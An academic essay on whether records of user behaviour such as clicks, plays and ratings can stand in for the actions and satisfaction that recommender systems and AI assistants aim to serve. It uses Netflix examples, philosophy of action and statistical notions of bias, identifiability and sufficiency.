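# Whether Records of Behaviour Can Stand In for Human Actions in Learned Objectives

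## Actions, records of actions, and objectives learned from them

Recommender systems, search engines and AI assistants learn from records of what people do with them, such as clicks, ratings, viewing times and server log entries. A system uses these records to estimate what to show a person next, and often also to estimate what counts as a good choice. The companies that build these systems usually want something other than clicks. A film service wants its members to enjoy the evening and keep their subscriptions, and a search engine is meant to help people find what they came for. Servers cannot measure enjoyment, so the systems use the records as a substitute.

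Researchers disagree about how far records of behaviour can stand in for human actions. In *When proxy-driven learning is no better than random*, Zobel, Vázquez-Abad and Lin (2022) argue that the substitution always leaves something out, because a computer works with literal representations of human actions, not the actions themselves. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) treat the problem as one of inference. They argue that behaviour is evidence of what people want, but that inferring their wants from it requires a theory of how wants produce behaviour. Much of the disagreement depends on the meaning of a few terms, which are easiest to define using a single case.

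### Ten minutes of a film

A person opens Netflix on a weekday evening to look for a film. She scrolls, clicks a title, watches ten minutes and leaves.

What she did is an action, meaning something a person does for a reason, under some description of what they are doing. The same thumb movement can be a different action under a different description. She might press play to try out a film, to put on background noise, or to check whether this is the one she saw last year. She might leave because she is giving up on the film or because she is answering the door.

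A trace is the record that an action leaves in a system. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that builds the entire Netflix homepage. The model reads each event in a member's history as four symbols, which give the title, the type of action, the time and the duration, with times and durations grouped into ranges. If a member played a film for ten minutes today, the symbols would stand for the film, "play", "today" and the range that includes ten minutes. None of them would record why she played it. Netflix also keeps the page she was looking at and her responses to it.

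*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes another Netflix system, a ranker built on a large language model, which has to fit a member's history into a limited amount of text. The system keeps long plays and thumbs-up in detail and leaves out very short plays, because they improve ranking quality too little to justify the computation needed to process them. If ten minutes counts as very short, the model's input will not include the evening's viewing.

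The target is what the designer wants the system to serve, such as the person's satisfaction, intention or considered preference. Wang and colleagues name user satisfaction as the target for GenPage. A proxy is a quantity that the system computes from traces and the designer uses in place of the target. Many proxies are available, and their values for the same evening differ widely.

Papers on recommender systems offer several ways to score a member who clicks on a recommended 100-minute film and stops watching after ten minutes. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) begins with the simplest reward, which is 1 if the member clicks and 0 otherwise, so she scores 1. *FlexRec* (2026) uses the watch ratio, which is viewing time divided by the length of the video. Researchers use this measure mostly for short clips, but here it would give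 her 0.1. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) counts a title as consumed once somebody has watched it for a preset number of minutes, so she scores 1 or 0 depending on the threshold. The reward system behind GenPage assigns a number to every title that a member saw on the page. Wang and colleagues explain that a film watched for only ten minutes earns less than a series binged in a night, and that a title the member abandons earns a negative reward. They don't say whether stopping a film after ten minutes counts as abandoning it.

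The evening can count as a full success, a tenth of a success, nothing, or a failure, even though the trace is the same in every case.

In the version of GenPage that Netflix tried on live traffic, training then works as follows. The sign of the reward becomes a label *y* (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and its size becomes a weight *w*. The model gives each title a score *s*, and training adjusts the scores to make this sum small:

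−Σ *w* [ *y* log σ(*s*) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − σ(*s*)) ]

Here σ is the function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If she earned the film a small penalty, she lowers its score slightly for people with histories like hers, while somebody who binges a series raises that series' score a lot. Suppose nine people abandon a title at a penalty of 1 each and a tenth loves it for a reward of 9. Leaving aside the random negative examples that the method adds, the sum is smallest where σ(*s*) is 9/18, or one half, so the enthusiast exactly offsets the nine who left. To build a page, the model picks the row or title with the highest score, adds it, and repeats. This procedure increases the reward that titles are expected to collect, and the formula has no term for satisfaction.

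Netflix does try to tie the two together by tuning the rewards in A/B tests, which give random groups of members different versions of the service and compare the outcomes. But those outcomes are also traces of behaviour. GenPage won its test by raising a "core user engagement metric" by 0.24%. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), another study of Netflix, measures engagement by hours viewed, number of plays, days with at least one play, and distinct titles played. Ten minutes of a film adds a sixth of an hour to hours viewed. If those minutes count as a play, and the member watched nothing else that day and had never played the film before, they add one to each of the other three measures. Zielnicki and colleagues argue that engagement is a strong proxy for the value of recommendations to the firm because it correlates with satisfaction and retention, but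 they decline to make precise claims about the value to users.

A learned objective is an objective function whose content comes from traces, unlike a hand-written proxy such as "one point per click". The ranker that Li and colleagues describe has an objective that is at least partly learned. Because long-term outcomes are noisy and arrive late, Netflix fits separate models to historical data to estimate how strongly a given short-term event is associated with outcomes such as returning to the service or exploring more of the catalogue. These estimates determine how much each example counts in training. The value assigned to watching ten minutes of a film therefore depends on what other people did after watching ten minutes of something, rather than on anyone's decision.

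### Three ways from traces to an objective

The commonest method is to predict the trace and rank by the prediction. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives the general form: a function s(u, i, c) estimates the utility of showing item *i* to user *u* in context *c*, and the system shows the items that score highest. The social network X works this way. It released the code of its main feed on 20 January 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land, and the model in it predicts, for each candidate post, how likely the user is to like it, reply, repost, follow the author, block the author, report the post, and so on through some fifteen signals. The score is a weighted sum,

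score = Σ *w*ₖ · P(the user does *k*),

with positive weights on the welcome responses and, as PPC Land notes, negative ones on responses like blocking. When Twitter, as X then was, published its formula in 2023, it had the same shape; the Knight First Amendment Institute called it the first engagement formula that a major platform had made public. The traces supply the probabilities. The weights are a judgement about what a reply is worth compared with a block, and no quantity of replies and blocks will settle that.

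Another method fits a reward model, which assigns a score to an output, to people's ratings or comparisons. Developers of chat assistants typically show a person two answers and ask which is better. They then fit a score *r* so that the probability of preferring answer *a* to answer *b* equals σ(r(*a*) − r(*b*)), and train the assistant to produce answers with high *r*. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rating is also a trace of an action, and people rate for their own reasons, even though asking them sounds closer to the target than predicting their clicks. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) fits a reward model to the "love" reactions that users gave to messages from the assistant Meta AI, using a million conversations, a tenth of which had such a reaction. The answers that scored highest were often warm farewells, apparently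 because users had been pressing the heart to say goodbye. The model was also poor at separating factual from non-factual answers, and its developers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

Film ratings have a similar history. Netflix dropped its five-star scale in 2017, and Tubefilter (2017) quotes its product chief, Todd Yellin, on the gap between the stars people gave and the films they watched: "What you do versus what you say you like are different things." Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* explains that the company would take a thumbs-up to mean that the member likes the title and wants to see similar suggestions. The button thus combines two judgments, but a person can admire a war documentary without wanting another. Frankel's *Netflix Adds Double Thumbs-Up to Content Recommendation Game* reports that members later complained in surveys that one thumb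 wasn't enough to express how they felt, and the company added a second.

The film viewer gave no thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and many people never give one. Pan and colleagues predict the missing rating from what they have observed, including short-term viewing patterns. They acknowledge that this is circular. The objective then includes a term for approval, but in her case the system computes that term from her ten minutes of viewing.

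One can also work backwards from a sequence of actions to a goal that would make sense of it. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, does this formally by looking for a reward function that someone's behaviour would serve well. In the viewer's case, the sequence helps explain why she left. If she opens another comedy straight afterwards and watches it to the end, she probably wanted a comedy, but not this one. If she comes back to the same film the next evening and finishes it, the doorbell is the more likely reason. Pan and colleagues mention members who play a few minutes of a show on the first day and take several weeks to complete it.

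Companies already use rough versions of such reasoning. *SaFRO* (2026), on search for short videos, takes a reworded query as a sign that the first results failed the user, and sets the satisfaction reward for that query to zero. This guess is sensible but will sometimes be wrong, since people also reword a query because the first results taught them a better term. Zielnicki and colleagues built a more elaborate model using data on two million Netflix users and about 7,000 titles. It condenses the sequence of titles a person has watched into a current state of preference, then adds a bonus to any title that Netflix was recommending at the time. This lets them separate a title's appeal from the effect of its place on the screen. To check the model, they ran an experiment that randomly made some categories of title more prominent and others less, and measured how viewing shifted between titles.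 The model's predictions correlated with the measured shifts at 0.86, which is good evidence that it captures how people choose but doesn't show how glad they were of the choice afterwards.

### Why perfect click prediction can miss

Take two films and suppose that Netflix shows each to 100 people. Forty click on the first and five of them enjoy it. Twenty click on the second and fifteen enjoy it. A system that predicts clicks without error puts the first film on top, and it has made no mistake about clicks. If nobody enjoys a film without clicking on it, then

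P(enjoys) = P(clicks) × P(enjoys, given a click),

and click data bear only on the first factor. More of them will sharpen 0.40 and 0.20 to any number of decimals without touching the 5 in 40 or the 15 in 20. Kleinberg and colleagues make the point in general terms: better predictions of behaviour do not by themselves give clearer inferences about mental states. The error can also run the other way. In web search, as Zobel and colleagues observe, a person may click on nothing because the summary on the results page already answered the question.

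Clicks can still be useful. A system can rank films well as long as the films that draw more clicks are generally the ones people enjoy more, and often they are. Pan and colleagues call the click a strong baseline and accept it as a reasonable reward in advertising, where clicks may be what the designer wants. Kleinberg and colleagues say the problem does not arise for a company that cares only about engagement.

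Pan and colleagues report that at Netflix, models that do better on historical data often bring flat or even worse results in A/B tests. They consider the models' improvement real and usually attribute the poor test results to a proxy that does not fully match long-term satisfaction. Their remedy is to refine the proxy, for instance by also counting whether people finish what they start. This would identify a viewer who abandoned a film, but not one who fell asleep and let it run to the end.

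### Three separate questions

Arguments about such cases tend to treat three separate questions as one. One is whether a trace can represent an action at all. Four symbols describe the viewer's evening. Adding more might capture what she was doing, or it may be that no finite list of fields could.

A record of behaviour can differ from its target by being incomplete or biased. It is incomplete if it lacks a distinction that matters, such as whether a viewer stopped a film because it was dull or because the doorbell rang. It is biased if, for example, a film got its clicks because it sat in the top row. Every estimate of the film's appeal will then be too high, however many evenings of data Netflix adds.

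A further question is what learning can recover, and from which assumptions. Kleinberg and colleagues compare behavioural data to sonar, where converting an echo time into a distance requires physics. Answering the question about representation does not settle this one. Suppose no log records why people leave a film. Netflix could still ask a few thousand of those who left after ten minutes, and learn quite accurately what share of them disliked the film, provided those who reply resemble those who don't.

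## The argument that a record of an action always leaves something out

A survey can restore a distinction that a log lacks, but only after somebody has noticed that it is missing. From this, Zobel and colleagues argue more generally that a learning system can observe only the behaviours its designers defined beforehand, use only the features they specified and optimise only the measures they knew of. Engineers can correct wrong entries and replace missing ones, but Zobel and colleagues hold that even a log without errors would leave out something about what people did.

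They state the claim briefly and give most of their paper to simulated recommenders that fail while their measurements report success. Spelled out, the claim seems to need four premises:

1. A system receives only codes that somebody fixed in advance, such as "play", "click" or a range of durations.
2. Different actions produce the same code.
3. The target depends on differences between actions that share a code.
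4. No finite number of extra fields removes every such case.

Let *c*(*a*) be the code that action *a* leaves, and *T*(*a*) the target's value when somebody does *a*. Premise 2 requires two actions with *c*(*a*) = *c*(*b*), and premise 3 requires that *T*(*a*) ≠ *T*(*b*) for some such pair. For the viewer who left after ten minutes, *a* might be giving up on a dull film and *b* answering the door. Any proxy computed from the codes has the same value for both actions, so it must be wrong about at least one. Under premise 4, some such pair remains however many fields the designers add to *c*.

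### Codes fixed in advance

The first premise is close to a description of how engineers build such systems, a process the computer scientist Philip Agre described in detail. In *Surveillance and capture*, he contrasts two ways of thinking about computers and privacy. One is the familiar image of Big Brother watching, which comes from the history of secret police. The other, which Agre calls "capture", is that organisations systematically rearrange what people do so that computers can track it in real time.

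In *Changing Places*, Agre (2001) divides capture into five stages, and a lending library illustrates most of them. An analyst studies how the library works and reduces it to a set of elements: patrons, books, and the actions of checking a book out, returning it and declaring it missing. The analyst then writes a grammar, in the sense used in formal language theory, that generates every permitted sequence of these actions. The library imposes the grammar on its users, for instance by using a theft detector and a guard at the door to stop people leaving with books they haven't checked out. Staff put bar codes on the books and scan them so that a computer can track each loan. As the records accumulate, people find other uses for them, including quality control, marketing and surveillance.

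Loan records are good largely because the library changed what counts as borrowing. Other activities are harder to redefine this way. A device that helps people run a meeting would have to detect whether the meeting has begun or the participants are still making small talk, and no physical measurement settles that. According to Agre, its designers have three unattractive options: confine the device to quantities like temperature, make everyone follow a detailed procedure, or have the device infer what is happening from rough cues that will sometimes be wrong, as recommenders that learn from clicks mostly do.

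The premise needs qualifying, because a fixed set of elements can produce endlessly many records. Carrigan (2023), in *How platforms shape the parameters of agency*, quotes Agre's comparison with English, whose speakers make endlessly many sentences from a finite vocabulary. People in a captured activity can likewise make endlessly many sequences from the permitted actions. Someone who plays ten minutes of a film, stops, and finishes it the next evening has produced a sequence that no designer had to list. With a chat assistant, the elements are as small as letters, so a person can type "I stopped because the doorbell rang" and give a reason that nobody had made a field for.

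The premise is therefore true of the elements, but it is much less restrictive than it sounds. It limits a system that receives one click per film far more than a system that reads prose. If records must always leave something out, there must be another reason.

### One movement, several actions

The standard example of different actions with the same outward record comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, though most readers know it from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's retelling in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (Geertz, 1973). Two boys each rapidly contract the right eyelid, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A third boy imitates the wink to make his own friends laugh and, unsure of his talent, practises at home in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same contraction in each case, even if the boy who winked was faking to make outsiders believe in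 a conspiracy that did not exist.

Ryle called a report of the eyelid movement a "thin description". A "thick description" would include the fact that the boy at the mirror is practising a parody of a friend's wink. According to Geertz, the winker, unlike the twitcher, acts deliberately, addresses someone in particular, conveys a particular message, follows a socially established code, and does so without the rest of the company knowing.

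On Ryle's view, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, doing something is behaving in a certain way, not performing a mental act plus a physical one. A boy who contracts his eyelid on purpose, among people who treat that as a secret signal, has winked, and winking requires no further inner act of meaning it. Much of the difference between a wink and a twitch therefore lies outside the boy's head, in who else was present and what conventions they shared. A camera pointed at his eyelid misses the difference partly because it doesn't record these circumstances.

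In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man pumping water into the cistern of a house after somebody has poisoned the source. He is moving his arm, working the pump, filling the cistern and poisoning the people in the house. Anscombe counts these as four descriptions of a single action. The action can be intentional under some descriptions and not others, since the man may not know about the poison.

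Whoever designs a log has to choose among descriptions of an action, and usually chooses one that a server can verify. A father who puts on a cartoon so that he can cook is starting a video stream, keeping a toddler quiet, and teaching the service that his household likes cartoons. The log contains the first description, and he would give the second if asked. He may not know that he is doing the third, as Zobel and colleagues note that a user may be unaware that the system is learning from their behaviour.

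The sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch drew a distinction in *The Shape of Actions* (1998) that limits how far the premise applies. They call an action mimeomorphic if people aim to do it with the same behaviour each time, so that somebody who didn't know its purpose could reproduce it by copying the movements. Keying in a door code is roughly mimeomorphic. Polimorphic actions require different behaviour in different social situations, and only a person who understands the situation can tell what would count as doing the same thing again. Greeting a colleague is polimorphic, because saying "good morning" to the same person over and over in one morning soon stops counting as a greeting.

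A log of key presses captures most of what someone does when entering a door code. Pressing play is just as easy to copy, but people do it as part of a larger action, such as finding a film the whole family will tolerate, and no one could do that by repeating another family's movements. A record of a copyable action can be nearly complete as a description of that action, but it leaves something out when a designer uses it as a record of the larger one.

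### Does the target depend on what the code loses?

A proxy need only preserve the distinctions that would change what the system should do. A thermometer reading omits the position of every molecule in the room, but this is harmless when someone is deciding whether to open a window, because the decision doesn't depend on where the molecules are.

Decision theory makes this exact. Let *U*(*d*, *a*) be the value of response *d* to a person who did *a*, where a response might be the next film to recommend. The cost of working from codes is

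*L* = E[ max over *d* of *U*(*d*, *a*) ] − E[ max over *d* of E( *U*(*d*, *a*) | *c*(*a*) ) ]

The first term is the average value a system could reach if it could tell all actions apart, and the second is the best average it can reach when it has only the code. *L* is zero whenever each code has one response that is best for everyone who produced that code.

Suppose 100 people play a comedy to the end, but 10 of them fall asleep while the other 90 watch. The service can then offer each person another comedy or a documentary, scoring 1 for a suitable offer and 0 for an unsuitable one. Suppose also that comedies suit the watchers and documentaries suit the sleepers. Because the log doesn't show who fell asleep, the best policy available is to offer everyone a comedy, which scores 90, whereas a complete record would allow 100. *L* is then 0.1 per person. If the sleepers love comedies too and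 had merely had a long day, the same policy scores 100 and *L* is zero, even though the log omits the same fact.

Premise 3 is therefore a claim about a particular target and a particular decision, and nobody can establish it by reflecting on records alone. Zobel and colleagues argue that because a representation cannot be as rich as the thing it describes, it cannot, in practice, be "sufficiently complete". This doesn't follow, because a very poor representation can be sufficient. In one of their own examples, newspaper categories such as politics, sport and culture can fail to match the features that interest a reader. Those categories are often inadequate for choosing one article for one reader, but they are good enough for an editor deciding how many pages to give to sport.

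The premise is nonetheless very plausible for the target that Zobel and colleagues have in mind, a person's satisfaction, and Ryle supplies a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle* quotes his remark that our actions, unlike our mere reactions, either succeed or fail. Whether an action succeeded depends on what the person was trying to do. Someone who watches ten minutes of a film has fully succeeded if she wanted to check whether she had seen it before, but has failed if she wanted an evening's entertainment. If a designer wants to serve people's purposes, the target depends directly on the distinction the code lacks.

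### Whether more fields would help

The obvious response to a missing distinction is to record it. Zobel and colleagues grant that developers can fix any specific limitation once they know of it, but maintain that adding features cannot resolve the difficulty in general. These claims are compatible, because together they mean that every list of fields misses something, but what is missing can differ from list to list.

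Ryle's example of the boys shows how fields might be added to a record one after another. A field for whether the movement was deliberate separates the wink from the twitch but groups the parody with the wink. A field for sincerity separates out the parody, and distinguishing the boy at the mirror then requires a field for whether he has an audience. Geertz remarks that the complications could continue, "if not practically without end, at least logically so." He thus concedes that the series may end in practice, since a given playground may contain only two kinds of boy.

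Geertz and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman go further. In a passage that the blog Cultural Studies Now (2017) quotes from the same essay, Geertz calls the analysis of culture "intrinsically incomplete" and adds that it becomes less complete the deeper it goes. Suchman studied people using a machine designed to be intelligent and interactive. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, she argues that an action's meaning depends on its particular context, which is always open-ended and which people elaborate as they go along. If she is right, no one could write out the relevant context beforehand. But a machine that responds the same way whatever the circumstances is at least predictable, and the abstract of *Plans and Situated Actions* calls the machine's insensitivity to circumstances a central design resource as well as a fundamental limitation.

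These arguments concern understanding, and an ethnographer who wants to understand a ritual has no natural point at which to stop adding detail. A recommender can stop once it has enough detail to choose the best response. Suppose it must fill one slot from a catalogue of 7,000 titles. People's actions then fall into at most 7,000 groups, according to which title would be the best response. A single field that named the right group would reduce *L* to zero, however many shades of meaning the actions had. For a yes-or-no decision, one bit would be enough. Premise 4 is therefore false as a statement about all possible fields whenever the target is settled and the choice is among finitely many responses.

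A service can add a column headed "enjoyed it", but it must fill that column from a sensor, further behaviour or the person's own answer. Answering is itself an action, and a person may tick "yes" because she enjoyed the film, because it was the quickest way to close the window, or because she wants to see more from that director. The users who pressed a heart to say goodbye to Meta AI's assistant were using a field suited to expressing love. Premise 2 therefore applies again to whatever fills the new column.

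This suggests a version of premise 4 that survives, which is that when a machine fills a field from traces, the designer has no guarantee that everyone with the same entry is alike in the respect that matters. The entries could still be right nearly all the time. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper on personal assistants that are always present, Ferreira (2026) imagines an assistant receiving an alert that its user has not moved for hours. Combined with a playback log, such an alert would identify most sleeping viewers. Ferreira says that the assistant never observes the person's condition directly and has to keep its estimate open to correction. A viewer who hasn't moved might be absorbed in the film. But if the sensor let the service identify nine of the ten sleepers in the example above, without mistaking any watcher for a sleeper, *L* would fall from 0.1 to 0.01,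 and its engineers would probably have more important problems to fix.

Many gaps in records also persist because people often have to supply the detail themselves, which takes work. Agre mentions software for recording the reasons behind design decisions. If it makes designers break down their reasoning too finely, entering it slows the design itself, and the effort can outweigh any later benefit.

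### People also have only behaviour to go on

Someone might object that, if the argument were right, people couldn't tell winks from twitches either. They do so every day without seeing each other's intentions. If behaviour is enough for them, it should in principle be enough for a machine.

According to The Philosophers' Magazine, Ryle held that all talk of mental activity refers to outward, observable behaviour, and that people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by observing what they do. On this view, a sufficiently broad record would contain everything that makes a wink a wink. So although Ryle's example best supports premise 2, his view gives little support to the idea that the missing part is permanently hidden.

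The magazine's reply uses the example of picturing a horse, where something plainly happens but no movement need reveal it. Ryle himself later became preoccupied with reflective thinking because it seemed to be this kind of activity. Similarly, a viewer might face the screen while planning tomorrow's dinner. Her posture and playback log could match those of someone absorbed in the plot, at least for a while.

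People don't need to settle this dispute in daily life, because they rarely judge an action from the movement alone. They know the conventions and often the person, they remember what happened earlier, and they can ask. A story in Geertz's field notes shows how much depends on this context. According to his informant, robbers in the highlands of Morocco attacked a Jewish trader called Cohen in 1912 and killed two of his guests. A traditional trade pact meant he was owed several times the value of the stolen goods, so he went with a friendly sheikh and a party of armed men and seized the robbers' flocks. The robbers' tribe rode out ready to fight, but when they saw who the supposed thieves were, they sat down to negotiate and agreed on 500 sheep. As Cohen drove his sheep home, French officers heard the animals and asked what was going on. He told them the truth, but they didn't believe him.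 They accused him of spying for the rebels, imprisoned him and took the sheep.

The tribesmen understood that an armed raid was a claim for damages because they lived by the same pact. The French misunderstood the raid even though they had the sheep in front of them and an honest explanation from the man himself, and looking more closely at the sheep would not have helped them.

The objection therefore refutes the view that behaviour can never reveal an intention. It doesn't show that the record is enough by itself, since people who read behaviour well also use a great deal of prior knowledge. A model that has learned from millions of other people's histories has some prior knowledge too. Whether that can replace knowledge of a shared practice depends on what the model has to assume about how intentions produce behaviour, and there are formal limits on what it can infer without such assumptions.

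### A transfer, a chess move, a click and a sleeper

When a customer sends £500 from her bank account, the bank records the payment in codes fixed long ago, and the same entries could result from paying rent, helping a brother or obeying a fraudster on the telephone. These differences don't matter if the target is a correct account of who holds how much money. The bank also makes the payment by debiting one account and crediting the other, so the record does more than describe it. Agre cites double-entry bookkeeping as a grammar that organisations impose on the handling of money, and here making the entry has become part of the act. If a court later finds that the payment was void, it will correct this by ordering another entry.

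Now suppose the bank wants to protect its customers from fraud. It wants to treat a deceived customer differently from a willing one, but both press the same buttons and leave the same entries. It can ask for the purpose of the payment, though a competent fraudster will have told the victim what to answer. The transfer is the same as before, but changing the target has made Premise 3 true of it.

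Similarly, the notation for a chess move is the same whether a player brings a knight to f3 out of habit, as part of a trap or through a slip of the mouse. The reason doesn't matter for deciding who is winning, because the move counts under the rules whatever the player intended. But a coach needs to know whether a bad move came from a misunderstanding or a slip, since only a misunderstanding calls for a lesson. Chess also has a convention for telling its own version of the wink from the twitch. Touching a piece over the board normally commits a player to moving it, so anyone who only wants to straighten a piece has to say so first.

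No comparable rule makes a click on a headline count as interest in the article. Readers click out of curiosity, to check a claim they believe is false, to find something to send to a friend, or by accident. If the target is a reader who is glad to have read the article, all four premises apply, with premise 4 in its weaker form. Reading time would separate most accidental clicks from real reading, but it would be less useful for telling pleased readers from those who finished the article angry.

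Clicks have a further difficulty, which Agre describes using the example of an electronic display for passers-by. A camera watched people's heads, and the system took a glance at the display as a sign of interest in the current topic. Agre thinks this is reasonable while mistakes do little harm. But once people realised that their head movements affected the display, they wanted to use them as controls, and the designers had not built the glance to be a command. The evidence is slight, since it comes from the developers' informal experience with their own system, but the mechanism is easy to recognise. Somebody who expects one click on a celebrity story to bring twenty more like it may refuse to click on a story she would like to read. Her restraint is a new kind of action that exists only because of how the system treats clicks. This supports premise 4 better than the endless series of winking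 boys does, because the designers' own choice of codes gives people reasons to act in ways that the codes don't fit.

When a film plays to a sleeping viewer, most of the record doesn't describe an action. She acted when she pressed play, but after she fell asleep, the log for the remaining hour describes only the player. If the target is her enjoyment, the service will count the film as a success even though she missed much of it. Some people do put on a familiar film to fall asleep, and for them a completed play is a fair sign of success, although the best next recommendation would be something equally soothing.

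The sleeper is the most striking of the four cases and probably the easiest to fix, because sleep is a bodily state that sensors can detect fairly well. Netflix also uses a cruder method. It interrupts a long run of episodes to ask whether anyone is still watching. This is capture on a small scale, since the company asks for a deliberate act so that its log will contain one.

Premises 1 and 2 are true of the transfer and the chess move as well as the click, so they can't explain why some records serve so much better than others. Premise 3 mostly explains the difference. It is false when a rule makes the recorded event count as the act and the designer wants only what the rule settles, as with an account balance or the result of a game. But recommenders built to satisfy people are meant to serve a person's reasons, the success of what she was attempting or her experience of it. Premise 3 is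 true in such cases, so Zobel and colleagues are right that the recommenders' proxies cannot match the target in every case. How much the mismatch matters depends on how often people with the same record need different responses, which has to be measured for each service.

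## How an incomplete record differs from a biased one

Zobel and colleagues insist that this mismatch is a problem of incompleteness, separate from bias. They use "bias" for faults such as badly chosen training data, wrong labels, missing entries and unbalanced categories. Engineers can hope to estimate the error in a record that is only biased and subtract it, but if the record lacks a distinction altogether, they cannot recover it by any calculation on that record.

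Statisticians use the word more broadly. If θ is the true value of some quantity and θ̂ₙ is an estimate of it from *n* observations, the bias is E[θ̂ₙ] − θ, the average error over many repetitions. Some biases shrink as *n* grows, and those are a minor nuisance. The troublesome ones stay. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the difference using height. Each reading from a ruler is the person's true height plus an error,

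ĥₙ = *h* + εₙ,

and if the errors average zero, the mean of many readings converges on *h*. Heights on dating websites behave differently. Jacobs and Wallach cite research by Toma and colleagues, who found that both men and women overstate their height there, and that men do so more often and by more. Averaging more profiles would give an ever more precise figure for the height that men claim to be. Somebody who knew that they add two centimetres on average could subtract it, but would have to learn the two centimetres from a tape measure, not from more profiles.

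### Thirty-seven clicks in a hundred

Clicks have a similar problem. Suppose a service shows a film to a large number of viewers. A fraction *w* of them want it, and all of these click. Of the rest, a fraction *e* click by accident. The click rate is then

*q* = *w* + *e*(1 − *w*).

A service that takes the click rate *q* as the share of viewers who want the film overestimates that share by *e*(1 − *w*). Rearranging the equation gives the correction, *w* = (*q* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). If *q* is 0.37 and the service knows that *e* is 0.10, then *w* is 0.30, and the correction removes the entire bias of 0.07.

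The log of clicks on the film does not contain *e*. The service might estimate it by showing some viewers a blank tile, which nobody could want, and counting the clicks. This requires the further assumption, which is plausible, that viewers accidentally click blank tiles about as often as film posters.

Without such an estimate, *w* = 0.16 and *e* = 0.25 fit the click rate equally well, since 0.16 + 0.25 × 0.84 is also 0.37. So does every other pair on the curve from *w* = 0.37, where no clicks are accidental, to *w* = 0, where all of them are. Adding viewers reduces the margin of error on *q*, from about 0.03 either way with a thousand viewers to about 0.001 with a million, but all the pairs on the curve still fit equally well.

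Under stated assumptions, a quantity θ is identifiable if different values of it always produce different distributions of data, that is, if θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′. Here *w* is identifiable if and only if the service knows *e*. Without knowing *e*, the service can still conclude from the log that *w* is at most 0.37. If it can also show that at most one uninterested viewer in ten slips, then *w* must lie between 0.30 and 0.37, which is precise enough for many decisions.

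The service could also be wrong about *e*. Suppose *w* is actually 0.30 and *e* is 0.10, but the engineers assume that *e* is 0.25. Their model is misspecified, meaning that it gives the wrong distribution of clicks even at the true value of *w*. It predicts a click rate of 0.475 there instead of 0.37. Nobody will notice the error, because nobody knows the true *w*. When the engineers fit the model, they get *w* = 0.16, which reproduces the observed click rate exactly. The good fit is therefore no evidence that they are right about how often accidental clicks occur.

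So calling a record "only biased" is a fairly strong claim. It presupposes that somebody knows, or can find out, how the bias arises, and this knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the biased data.

### Satisfied or regretful

Now change the target from wanting the film to being glad of having watched it. In one possible world, all of the 37% who clicked are satisfied. In another, all of them regret it. If *s* is the satisfied share of those who clicked, the probability of a particular log with *k* clicks from *n* viewers is

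*q*ᵏ(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

and *s* does not appear in it. The log has the same distribution in both worlds at any sample size. With accidental clicks, the data at least put a ceiling on *w*. They put no limit at all on *s*.

The service could ask people whether they were satisfied or had regrets, as it could with the viewers who left after ten minutes. If people answer honestly, one reply can distinguish universal satisfaction from universal regret. If opinions are mixed, a hundred replies from a random sample would estimate the proportion who were satisfied to within about 0.10.

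The technical term for what the click log lacks is sufficiency. Write *A* for the action, *C* for the code it leaves and *T* for the target. The code is sufficient for the target if, once somebody has the code, learning which action produced it would not change the probabilities:

P(*T* | *C*, *A*) = P(*T* | *C*).

When the action determines the target's value, as in the argument about codes above, this means that all actions with the same code have the same value of *T*. A record is representationally incomplete when it fails this condition. Such a record can still support the best decision every time, as in the example of the sleepers who loved comedies too.

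A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what a system can do about an insufficient record. Let I(*T*; *C*) be the mutual information between target and code, which is the average amount, in bits, by which seeing *C* reduces uncertainty about *T*. If *Z* is anything that a machine computes from *C* alone, then

I(*T*; *Z*) ≤ I(*T*; *C*).

No computation on a trace adds information about the intention behind it. When *w* is 0.30 and *e* is 0.10, the uncertainty about whether a given viewer wants the film is 0.88 bits before anyone looks at the log. Seeing whether she clicked removes 0.62 bits on average, and a network with a thousand times as many parameters cannot remove more from the same observation. Among people who clicked, the click removes no uncertainty about regret.

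The inequality limits what can be learned from a given record, but a service can enlarge the record, for instance by noting whether the viewer returned to the film the next evening. Knowledge of other people is still useful, because it lets the service turn a click into a probability, here 0.30/0.37, or about 0.81, that this viewer wanted the film. A crude system usually extracts far less than the record contains, so a better algorithm can still bring large gains before it reaches the limit.

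The 0.81 shows that a record can still be incomplete after its bias is corrected. The service has corrected its estimate of *w* perfectly, but it still can't tell which seven of every 37 clicks were slips. This doesn't matter for measuring the film's popularity, but it might matter for choosing the next film for one of those viewers.

Bias can also occur without incompleteness. If every man on a dating site added exactly two centimetres to his height, every profile would be wrong, but anyone who knew about the addition could subtract it and recover the true height. Bias is a property of an estimate, while incompleteness is a property of a record in relation to a target. An omission leads to bias when someone uses the record as an estimate of the target anyway. In the world where everyone regrets the film, a service that counts clicks as satisfied viewers has a bias of 0.37.

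### Measures that are too narrow or too broad

Psychologists who design tests have long used a closely related distinction. Samuel Messick, an educational testing researcher, named two threats to the validity of a measure. The first is construct underrepresentation, in which a test is too narrow and misses part of what it is supposed to measure, as when a mathematics exam consists entirely of algebra. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, in which scores vary for reasons unrelated to what the test is supposed to measure, as when the questions are so wordy that slow readers lose marks.

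In the film example, the accidental clicks are construct-irrelevant variance because they change the click rate even though nobody who made them wanted the film. The missing regret is construct underrepresentation. Messick counted both as failures of validity. Neither is usually easy to fix, because removing the accidental clicks and finding out about the regret both require a number from outside the log.

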